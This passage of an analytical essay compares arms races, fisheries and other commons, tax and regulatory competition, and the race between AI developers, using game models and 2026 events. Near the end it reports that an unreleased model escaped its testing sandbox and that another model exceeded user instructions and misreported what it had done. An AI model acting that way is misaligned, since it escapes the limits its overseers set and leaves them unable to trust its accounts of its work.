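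This makes a correlation fairly credible, but it doesn't establish that arms races cause war. Countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm, so hostility could produce both the race and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by calling for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. All of these studies start from disputes that had already become serious, so they provide little evidence about how often arms races create disputes. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He suspected they had missed some arms races, but an arms race is clearly not necessary for war.

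### What made agreements possible

The satellites that disproved the missile gap also made it easier to limit missiles. Silos, submarines and bombers are large and slow to build, so each side could count the other's from space. Each agreement also required the consent of only two governments. The first American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellite observation. The 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles also let inspectors visit the other side's bases. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

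Jervis's analysis helps explain why this worked. He argues that states cooperate most easily when each would lose little if the other cheated but a great deal if cooperation collapsed. Two countries with large nuclear forces that can survive an attack are close to that position. If Russia secretly deployed 50 warheads above the limit, the United States could still retaliate with hundreds of its own, so it could safely wait for evidence of cheating before responding. Waiting would be unsafe for a country that expected one hidden advance to decide the contest, and some people fear that a race between AI developers would be like that.

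Even so, the agreements have not lasted. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without a limit on their long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How America's 'best' became the enemy of the good") that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September.

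On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

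China makes an agreement harder to design because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Equal limits would require either deep American and Russian cuts or permission for China to build more. Trump said that the Chinese had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building, and that this would be hard for him. He also said that a country needs only about ten weapons. But at that level 50 hidden warheads would be decisive, so very deep cuts would require far stricter inspection than New START did. In a small sign of movement, the Arms Control Association notes, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control.

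### Competition and control of the state

These races support premise 2, with qualifications. Governments that feared falling behind usually armed in response, even when their advisers understood that the rival would do the same. But they didn't always match the rival's numbers, and how strongly they reacted depended on how dangerous they thought falling behind would be.

The record on premise 4 is mixed. Britain and Germany failed to agree on limits, but the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded despite being enemies. Their success supports Shulman's view that a few great powers can restrain themselves when the alternative might kill their leaders. But the first American–Soviet limits came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and their combined arsenals kept growing for more than a decade afterwards. A remedy this slow helps only if the loss is still reversible by the time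 the remedy arrives.

The analogy is weakest on the loss of control. In Jervis's account, loss of sovereignty is the worst outcome for a state that holds back while its rival arms, so states built weapons partly to keep control of their own affairs. In the disempowerment argument, governments stay competitive by handing authority to AI, and people may lose control as a result. No weapons programme described here had that effect. The German monarchy fell in 1918 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but the monarchy fell after defeat in a world war, and the Soviet breakup had many causes besides military spending. In both cases other people took over the government.

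Nuclear weapons reduced leaders' practical control in one respect. A president with only minutes to respond to a warning of attack still has full authority over the decision, but depends almost entirely on sensors, procedures and advice that others prepared beforehand.

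## Shared resources that many users deplete

An arms race usually involves a few states that watch each other closely, but a fishery or pasture may have hundreds of users, each of whom bears only a small part of the damage they do. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) argues that most of what people call overexploitation of fisheries happens because the sea yields no economic rent, meaning income beyond the cost of fishing. An owner of the fish could earn rent by limiting the number of boats. If nobody owns the fish, more boats join until the rent is gone.

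Garrett Hardin gave the problem its name in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture gets the whole value of the animal but suffers only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin saw two remedies, private ownership and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

### Ten users and their agents

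Suppose ten users share a fishery, and each unit of use yields 100 minus the total number of units. If they use 50 units in all, each unit yields 50 and the total yield is 2,500, the highest possible. With equal shares, each user has 5 units and gets 250.

If one of them takes a sixth unit, total use rises to 51 and each unit yields 49. That user gets 6 × 49 = 294, a gain of 44, while the other nine lose 5 each, or 45 together. The group is worse off by 1, but the others have the same reason to take more.

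An extra unit earns its user about 100 minus total use, but it also lowers by 1 the yield of each unit the user already has. A user with x units therefore stops adding more when x equals 100 minus total use. With ten equal users, total use is 10x, so x = 100/11, or about 9.1. Total use is then about 91 and total yield about 826, which leaves each user with about 83 instead of 250.

The loss depends heavily on the number of users:

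| Users | Total use | Total yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 67 | 2,222 |
| 10 | 91 | 826 |
| 100 | 99 | 98 |

Even without an agreement, two rivals lose only a ninth of the best possible yield, whereas a hundred lose 96%. This somewhat supports Shulman's view that a world with a few great powers is safer than one with many.

If each of the ten users hires a perfectly faithful and more capable agent, the total yield is still 826, as with the two boards. Greater capability could even lower the yield. If the users had been taking 7 units each out of habit, their total yield would have been 2,100, and agents that corrected this mistake would reduce it to 826.

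The agents can do better if they can make binding agreements. If all ten bind their principals to 5 units each, every principal gets 250. But suppose nine agree and the tenth stays out. If the nine then act as one user, they use 33 units between them, the outsider uses another 33, and each side gets 1,111. The outsider keeps its whole 1,111, while the nine split theirs and get 123 each. That is still more than the 83 each would get without an agreement, so the nine have a reason to go ahead without the tenth. The tenth's faithful agent can foresee this and refuse to sign, and so can everyone else's.

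Kosoy's conditional commitment, which worked for the two boards, therefore needs an addition here. Either the agreement must really lapse if anyone refuses, or the others must penalize an outsider by more than 861. Honesty and skill alone do not change the 826, but experiments with AI agents that share a resource can test whether the agents find such arrangements.

### The collapse of the northern cod

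Europeans have fished for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for about five hundred years. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) puts the yearly catch at 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes until the 1950s, though Holm, Hayes and Nicholls (2022) object in *Comment on “Five centuries of cod catches in eastern Canada”* that its historical record is incomplete. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a report for Canada's parliament, gives about 250,000 tonnes a year for the century before 1950. The 1968 catch of about 810,000 tonnes was more than three times the higher estimate.

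Competition between countries explains that peak well. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, reports that Canada took about 120,000 tonnes in 1968 and fleets from twelve other countries took about 690,000. No country could keep the others out. An international commission introduced quotas in 1973, but they were too high to restrain anyone. In 1974 the fleets caught only about 372,000 tonnes of a 657,000-tonne quota. By 1978 the catch had fallen below 140,000 tonnes.

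In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. On average, only 3–5% of the cod stock was outside that limit, so one government now managed nearly all of it. But as Schijns and colleagues point out, Canada subsidised a fleet of its own, which went on overfishing. Rivalry between countries was therefore not the whole problem.

Bad estimates were part of the reason. Baird and his co-authors, who worked for the government, explain that scientists had relied too heavily on how much cod commercial boats caught for a given effort. This measure more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet became more efficient. Research surveys always gave lower estimates, and the scientists usually chose a figure about halfway between the two, without a good reason to weight them equally. They later concluded that the stock in 1986 had been only about 60% of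 their 1987 estimate.

Ministers may also have heard too little about scientists' doubts. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich (1997), in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, argue that the way the fisheries department linked science to management allowed it, intentionally or not, to suppress scientific uncertainty.

But bad estimates cannot explain the quotas after 1988. In January 1989, government scientists recommended a quota of 125,000 tonnes, but the fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses" and keep the stock about the same size. In 1990, a review panel under Leslie Harris urgently recommended less fishing, but the minister refused to cut that year's quota further because of the hardship a cut would cause. According to Oceans North (2019), a conservation group, scientists had again recommended 125,000 tonnes for 1990. Together, the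 1989 and 1990 quotas exceeded the scientists' advice by more than 180,000 tonnes. According to Emery, the spawning stock fell from about 400,000 tonnes in 1988 to between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992.

*Unnatural Disaster* (2000), by the advocacy group Probe International, blames politicians who subsidised fishing and allowed excessive catches to keep voters in work. That doesn't make the minister unfaithful in the sense used here, because he gave his reason openly and many of the people he served wanted the fishery's roughly 31,000 jobs protected. But the people he served also needed fish in later years, and they disagreed among themselves. Small-boat fishermen had questioned the state of the stock since the mid-1980s, when their catches fell.

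The Harris panel described how this pressure built up as the federal government licensed fishermen, the province licensed processing plants, and everyone with a licence expected enough fish to make a living. A larger quota helped each plant and town immediately but left less for everyone who hoped to fish later. People had begun to compete for fish through politics as well as at sea.

Foreign boats outside the 200-mile limit made matters worse. Canada estimated from surveillance that they caught about 49,000 tonnes in 1991. The European Community's official figure for its own boats was about 40% lower than Canada's estimate for them. But Canadian boats caught more than twice as much as all the foreign boats combined.

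Cold water probably contributed too. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) links the collapse of the region's marine life to extreme cold and overfishing, and estimates that cod deaths from causes other than reported fishing rose sharply in the early 1990s. A shortage of young fish is a less likely explanation. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman's *Why do fish stocks collapse?* examined six collapsed Canadian cod stocks and found no such shortage, and its test would almost certainly have detected a 20% fall in the number of young fish.

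The depletion of the 1960s is therefore a good example of a failure among rivals, but the final collapse is only partly one, because by then one government could have cut the catch on its own. That government first followed mistaken advice and later went against better advice.

Canada closed the fishery in July 1992 for what was meant to be two years, but didn't lift the moratorium until 2024. The spawning stock had reached about 542,000 tonnes by the start of 2026. Government scientists estimate a 70% chance that it is in their "Healthy Zone", but they had lowered the boundary of that zone. In 2025 the government roughly doubled the quota to 38,000 tonnes. Rebecca Schijns, the lead author of the five-century study, called this a political choice in an article quoted by Sustainable Fisheries UW. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* gives the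 quota for 2026–27 as 59,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026) has objected to that increase as well.

### Elinor Ostrom and the commons that lasted

Hardin's herdsmen cannot change their grazing rules, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that changed the rules for their shared resources without private owners or a government in charge.

One of her cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose records of shared land go back to 1224. In 1483 its residents formed an association to regulate the use of their high pastures, forests and waste land. A rule of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from each family's own land, so neighbours could easily judge how many cows a family was entitled to send. Buying land in the village did not give a newcomer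 grazing rights.

A local official fined people who sent too many cows, and he kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. The herders made the rules themselves and shared the summer's cheese in proportion to the number of cows each had sent. Ostrom doubted that communities like this had found the best possible rules, but Törbel's pastures were still productive after five centuries. Other communities failed, and Ostrom (2000) notes in *Reformulating the Commons* that many local users take no action to prevent the overuse of forests and inshore fisheries.

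She drew eight design principles from the cases that lasted. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested them against 77 separate cases from 91 later studies, and split three of the principles in two. The table shows how often communities succeeded in managing their resource with and without each condition, leaving out cases with no clear information.

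| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear physical limits to the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help make the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
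| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments respect users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local bodies work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every condition was associated with success, although the evidence for the last fell just short of statistical significance. The result for monitors who answer to users is the most relevant to faithful agents. In one Nepalese forest, local households paid and supervised the guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, local users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to take too much timber. The outcome seems to have depended on whom the guards answered to as well as on their presence.

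These are correlations, and success may sometimes cause the conditions. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was in trouble. Critics say that clear boundaries are too rigid for some users, such as herders in the Sahel who negotiate access as they move. Still, Cox and colleagues found much less support for the principles in abstract arguments than in field studies. Their cases are communities managing forests, water, pasture or fish, which provide no direct evidence about companies or great powers.

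### Why the ozone treaty worked better than climate treaties

No world government can fine states, so a treaty must give each government its own reason to join and comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and governments have phased out about 99% of these chemicals.

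In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States was one of the largest producers, and it could expect benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

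Other governments had less to gain, and the treaty changed their payoffs. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, the kind of penalty the ten users needed. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money to cover their costs. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Scientists could also detect violations. In 2018 they reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

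Climate policy had few of these advantages. Nearly every business and household depends on fossil fuels, and most of the benefit from one country's cuts goes to people elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets governments choose their own targets and sets no penalty for missing them, and the United States left it for the second time in January 2026. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Cheap solar panels and batteries may now help the way substitutes for CFCs did, by reducing what a country gives up when it cuts emissions.

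Shulman thought climate policy was a poor guide to AI because failure did not threaten leaders with imminent death. The ozone treaty suggests that agreement doesn't require such a threat, since cheap alternatives and penalties for countries that didn't join were enough. Whether a similar agreement on AI is possible therefore depends largely on how much advantage companies and states would give up by keeping people in control of it.

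### Livelihoods, territory and control

Not every principal lost in these cases. The owners of the foreign fleets may have done well from depleting the cod, because their ships could fish elsewhere when it ran out. Newfoundland's coastal towns could not move, and about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers needed emergency payments. The province's population fell by about a tenth over the next decade.

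These people lost their livelihoods but kept their political influence. They could still vote, and Canada could afford to help them. The government paid them at least 225 Canadian dollars a week and offered retraining and early retirement.

Climate change comes closer to a loss of control. Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state with about 10,000 citizens, could lose much of its land because of emissions from countries whose governments were mostly serving their own people. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia offers Tuvaluans 280 places a year to move there and promises to help if Tuvalu suffers a disaster or an attack. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making security arrangements with any other state. Tuvalu accepted the treaty freely and keeps its government, but the danger that made the treaty attractive came largely from other countries' choices, which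 Tuvalu had no power to change.

### Ostrom's conditions among companies and states that use AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence partly because institutions need their work. That influence resembles a shared pasture, because a company that replaces its staff with AI keeps all the savings, while the loss of bargaining power is spread among everyone who works for a living.

The companies that develop the most powerful AI form a clearly bounded group, because there are few of them and they need enormous data centres. The group of users, who decide whether to hand authority to AI, is much less clearly bounded, because almost any company or government office can rent or download an AI system.

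Monitoring is even harder, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a manager who signs a company's every decision has read any of them, whereas anyone in Törbel could count the cows. A faithful AI would tell its company's board the truth about this, but it would tell a regulator only if its principal or the law required it to. Evidence from the Nepalese forests suggests that auditors should answer to the people who stand to lose influence rather than to the company they audit.

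Rising penalties suit offences that do little harm the first time. One extra cow did not ruin the pasture or give its owner power over the village. Regulators can also impose rising fines on companies, at least while the companies remain subject to the law. Between states, trade restrictions could partly serve as penalties, as they did in protecting the ozone layer, unless the other states depend on the offender's chips or AI systems. If a single violation could give a state a decisive lead, a mild first penalty would come too late.

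The condition that users make the rules needs the most care. In Törbel, the herders who limited grazing were also the people who would have suffered from a ruined pasture. Companies that use AI are not in that position. The arithmetic of the ten users also applies to ten companies selling the same product, with total output in place of total use and a price equal to 100 minus output. If the companies form a cartel and agree to produce 50 units in total, their joint profit rises from 826 to 2,500, but their customers pay 50 per unit instead of 9. Companies that use AI could likewise keep an agreement that protects their own owners while everyone else loses influence, so the people whose influence is at stake would need to help write the rules.

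## Competition that lowers taxes, rules and safety standards

In a race to the bottom, each party lowers a tax, rule or safeguard because its rivals may do so. The parties compete for things that can move, such as factories, head offices and customers, so one party's gain is largely another's loss and the losers notice quickly. Unlike overfishing, which depletes a stock that may take decades to grow back, the race uses up nothing physical. Governments that have all cut their taxes could all restore them next year.

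Lowering a standard can also be an improvement. An empty fishery is bad for every fisherman, but competition may remove a pointless rule that burdens everyone. A race to the bottom is a collective-action failure only if all the parties would have preferred to keep the higher standard.

### Taxes on companies

Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $100 million will settle wherever the tax is lowest, and the best offer so far is 10%. A small country whose other companies earn $20 million collects $6 million a year at a rate of 30%. If it cuts its rate to just under 10%, it attracts the company and collects almost $12 million. A large country whose other companies earn $500 million would see its revenue fall from $150 million to about $60 million, so it keeps its rate at 30%. Small countries therefore have the most to gain from undercutting, and countries with a lot of profit that can't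 easily leave keep their rates well above zero.

According to the Tax Foundation, the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 24% in the mid-2020s. The American federal rate fell from 46% to 21%. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano tested whether competition was responsible in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), using data on 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. They found that when other countries' average rate fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points.

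A reaction of 0.7 is strong, but as in Richardson's equations, the race levels off when the reaction is below 1. If each country would cut its rate by one point without competition, their reactions to one another raise each country's total cut to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. Revenue has held up better than rates. Corporate taxes still bring in roughly 3% of national income in rich OECD countries, partly because governments closed exemptions as they cut rates and partly because profits grew.

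The finance ministers who cut tax rates were often serving their countries as well as they could, though companies also lobbied for the cuts. Not every country lost. Ireland has taxed most company profits at 12.5% since 2003. Excluding back taxes from Apple, it collected about €28 billion from companies in 2024, about six times as much as in 2014.

Tax competition resembles disempowerment more closely than an arms race does. A government keeps its full legal authority to raise its corporate tax rate but may not dare to, because it expects companies to leave. Human authority over AI could become nominal in the same way if every company that took decisions back from its AI lost its customers. But governments are less constrained than they sometimes suggest. Britain raised its main corporate tax rate from 19% to 25% in 2023, and governments can still tax wages, land and sales.

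Governments acted late to limit tax competition, and their solution is incomplete. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with revenue of at least €750 million. If a tax haven charges such a company 5%, the government of its home country collects the remaining 10 percentage points. If the home country declines, other countries where the company operates can collect them instead. The haven then gains little by charging 5%, because the company still pays 15% and the difference goes to other governments. This rule addresses the problem that the ten users of the fishery could not solve, which was that anyone who stayed out of the agreement did better than those who joined.

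A penalty for staying out of an agreement works only if the members can withstand retaliation for imposing it, and members of the minimum tax agreement gave way to the United States. Donald Trump disowned the agreement in January 2025, and Republicans in Congress then proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. The other G7 governments conceded that June. In January 2026 the wider group of almost 150 countries exempted multinationals with American parents from the two rules that let foreign governments collect the shortfall when a company is taxed below the minimum. These companies must still pay any minimum tax charged by the country where they earn the profit. Dozens of countries, including Britain, Japan and most members of the European Union, now apply the minimum, so it limits tax competition, but with an exception for companies based in the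 largest economy.

### Environmental rules that became stricter

The political scientist David Vogel collected cases of the opposite kind in *Trading Up* (1995). California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market was too large for carmakers to abandon, so they learned to build cleaner cars. Other states adopted California's rules, and in 1990 Congress brought the national limits close to California's. In Europe, German carmakers already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America, so strict European limits threatened them less than their French and Italian competitors, and Germany pressed for such limits. Vogel called this the California effect. He contrasted it with the Delaware effect, named after the state that attracts companies with favourable corporate law.

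Car exhaust limits are rules about a product, so they apply to every car sold in a market, wherever it was made. A government that tightens them doesn't put its own manufacturers at a disadvantage at home. A limit on what factories may discharge into rivers raises costs only for factories in that country, so the government is more tempted to relax it.

Evidence that competition weakens environmental rules is mixed. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), found that American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports. A 1% rise in those costs went with a rise of 0.2% in net imports from Mexico and 0.4% from Canada. Some production therefore moves, which is a precondition for a race to lower standards, but governments don't always respond by lowering theirs. Neal Woods (2006) found that American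 states relaxed their enforcement of surface-mining rules when it was stricter than that of competing states. David Konisky (2007) found that states enforcing federal pollution laws followed stricter competitors as well as laxer ones. One likely reason for the weak effects is that pollution control makes up only a few per cent of most industries' costs.

These cases are poor examples of collective failure among faithful agents, because in many of them no failure occurred. Where standards did fall, residents bore the pollution while owners and some workers gained, and voters could still demand stricter rules. The cases are more useful as a guide to regulating AI. A large market could require human review of the decisions behind any service sold there, whoever sells it, and this would work like the exhaust limits. But a company that uses AI to speed up its own research isn't selling anything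 at that stage, so a rule against this would work like a rule on factories, and the company can gain by moving the work abroad.

### Safety in aviation

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined whether competition was pushing the industry to adopt AI before it was safe. He found that companies were instead cautious, using AI first for jobs such as predicting when parts would need maintenance and moving slowly towards using it where lives depend on it.

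They had good reasons to do so, because a crash is impossible to hide, passengers and insurers react to it, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type. Safety therefore helps a company compete, and a loyal manager who wants the highest long-run profit will spend money on it. Under these conditions, competition would not push the two boards to cut safety.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of that protection. Boeing was losing orders to a new version of the Airbus A320 and wanted an updated 737 that existing pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. It added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and told pilots little about it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The American regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, some of whom had withheld information about the software, so the failure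 was partly due to disloyalty as well as competition. Regulators grounded the aircraft for well over a year, and Boeing lost more than $20 billion and corrected the design.

Competition lowered safety where neither customers nor the regulator could see the flaw, and the flaw was fixed only after the accidents. AI companies have similar incentives to avoid visible failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. But if people slowly lost influence over a company or a government, no single event would reveal the problem to everyone or give insurers a loss to price.

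### A model of the race to build powerful AI

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has an ability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

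A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader takes precautions s, the other team can overtake it by taking slightly less than s − d. Overtaking would be worth about s − d to that team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. So the second team stays behind as long as s is no greater than d/e, and the leader takes precautions of d/e, or the maximum of 1 if its lead is at least e. With complete enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader's precautions are only 0.1, and there is a 90% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 and the same lead, the chance is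 still 80%.

More teams usually make matters worse because the best two are likely to be closer together. If μ is 2, the average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five.

The model's most surprising result concerns information. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two completely hostile teams when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither its own ability nor its rival's | 0% |
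| Only its own ability | 33% |
| Both abilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either side's ability has to choose one level of precaution for every situation. It takes full precautions, because cutting corners helps only if the race turns out to be close but makes the team's AI more dangerous in every race it wins. A team that can see when the race is close cuts corners only then. More information can also make teams safer. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 56% to 42% when teams that already know their own ability also learn their rival's, because a team that is clearly ahead can be careful and still win.

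The model simplifies a great deal by assuming a single, winner-take-all race with no regulator and no way for teams to make agreements. Information that makes racing more dangerous may also be necessary for an agreement, because teams cannot agree to stop at a certain point if none of them knows who is close to it.

### Companies that held back in 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies now describe their own situation as a race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, backed the idea that September, saying that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*,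 2026). He had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

OpenAI had also slowed down without waiting for the others. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. In late September, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. According to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026), the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done.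 OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

A model that misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for its decision, as an airline does when it refuses to fly a faulty aircraft. The pause in training is better evidence that the company would give up an advantage for the sake of outsiders, because customers would not have seen the unreleased model's faults.

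No accident prompted Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than 6–12 months.

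*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes how one company's caution can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles the California effect, with scarce researchers in place of a large market. It is likely to spread practices that researchers value and that cost little, but it gives a company less reason to accept a long delay.

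Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there encourages its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if the safest company is still not safe enough. Amodei acknowledges the tension and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead.

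### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that one of Anthropic's measures, a six-week delay to the training run, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, or about 5–7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

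Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new AI model to develop better ones, matter more in the same model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei wants a law that would start at 60–90 days. The table shows the median delays Lifland expects if companies keep to these periods throughout the years of fastest progress.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all office work |
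|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

All these figures are uncertain because they come from a model of research that nobody has yet automated. They also measure only lost speed, so the 2–3 day figure may understate the value of the delay if the six weeks let Anthropic protect its weights from theft.

The delay is also too short to distinguish restraint from racing clearly. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes as much precaution as its lead allows, and a six-week delay fits within a lead of a few months. A company would contradict the model only if it kept holding back after a rival had caught up. By Amodei's figures, a delay of more than a year would use up American companies' whole lead over China, which limits what careful companies can do alone. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very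 small would take many years of slower development, so they consider an agreement with China probably necessary. Amodei puts more weight on American law, although he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

### Proposals for common limits

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no binding rules, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press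 ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and none of them requires anyone to slow down.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because cautious companies otherwise fall behind, and says its own pause came "at a real competitive cost".

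The two executives also warn that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). *Gradual Disempowerment* also concludes that alignment alone is not enough to keep people in control, but for a different reason. The executives' worry would apply to a single AI with no competitors, whereas Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on competition between institutions.

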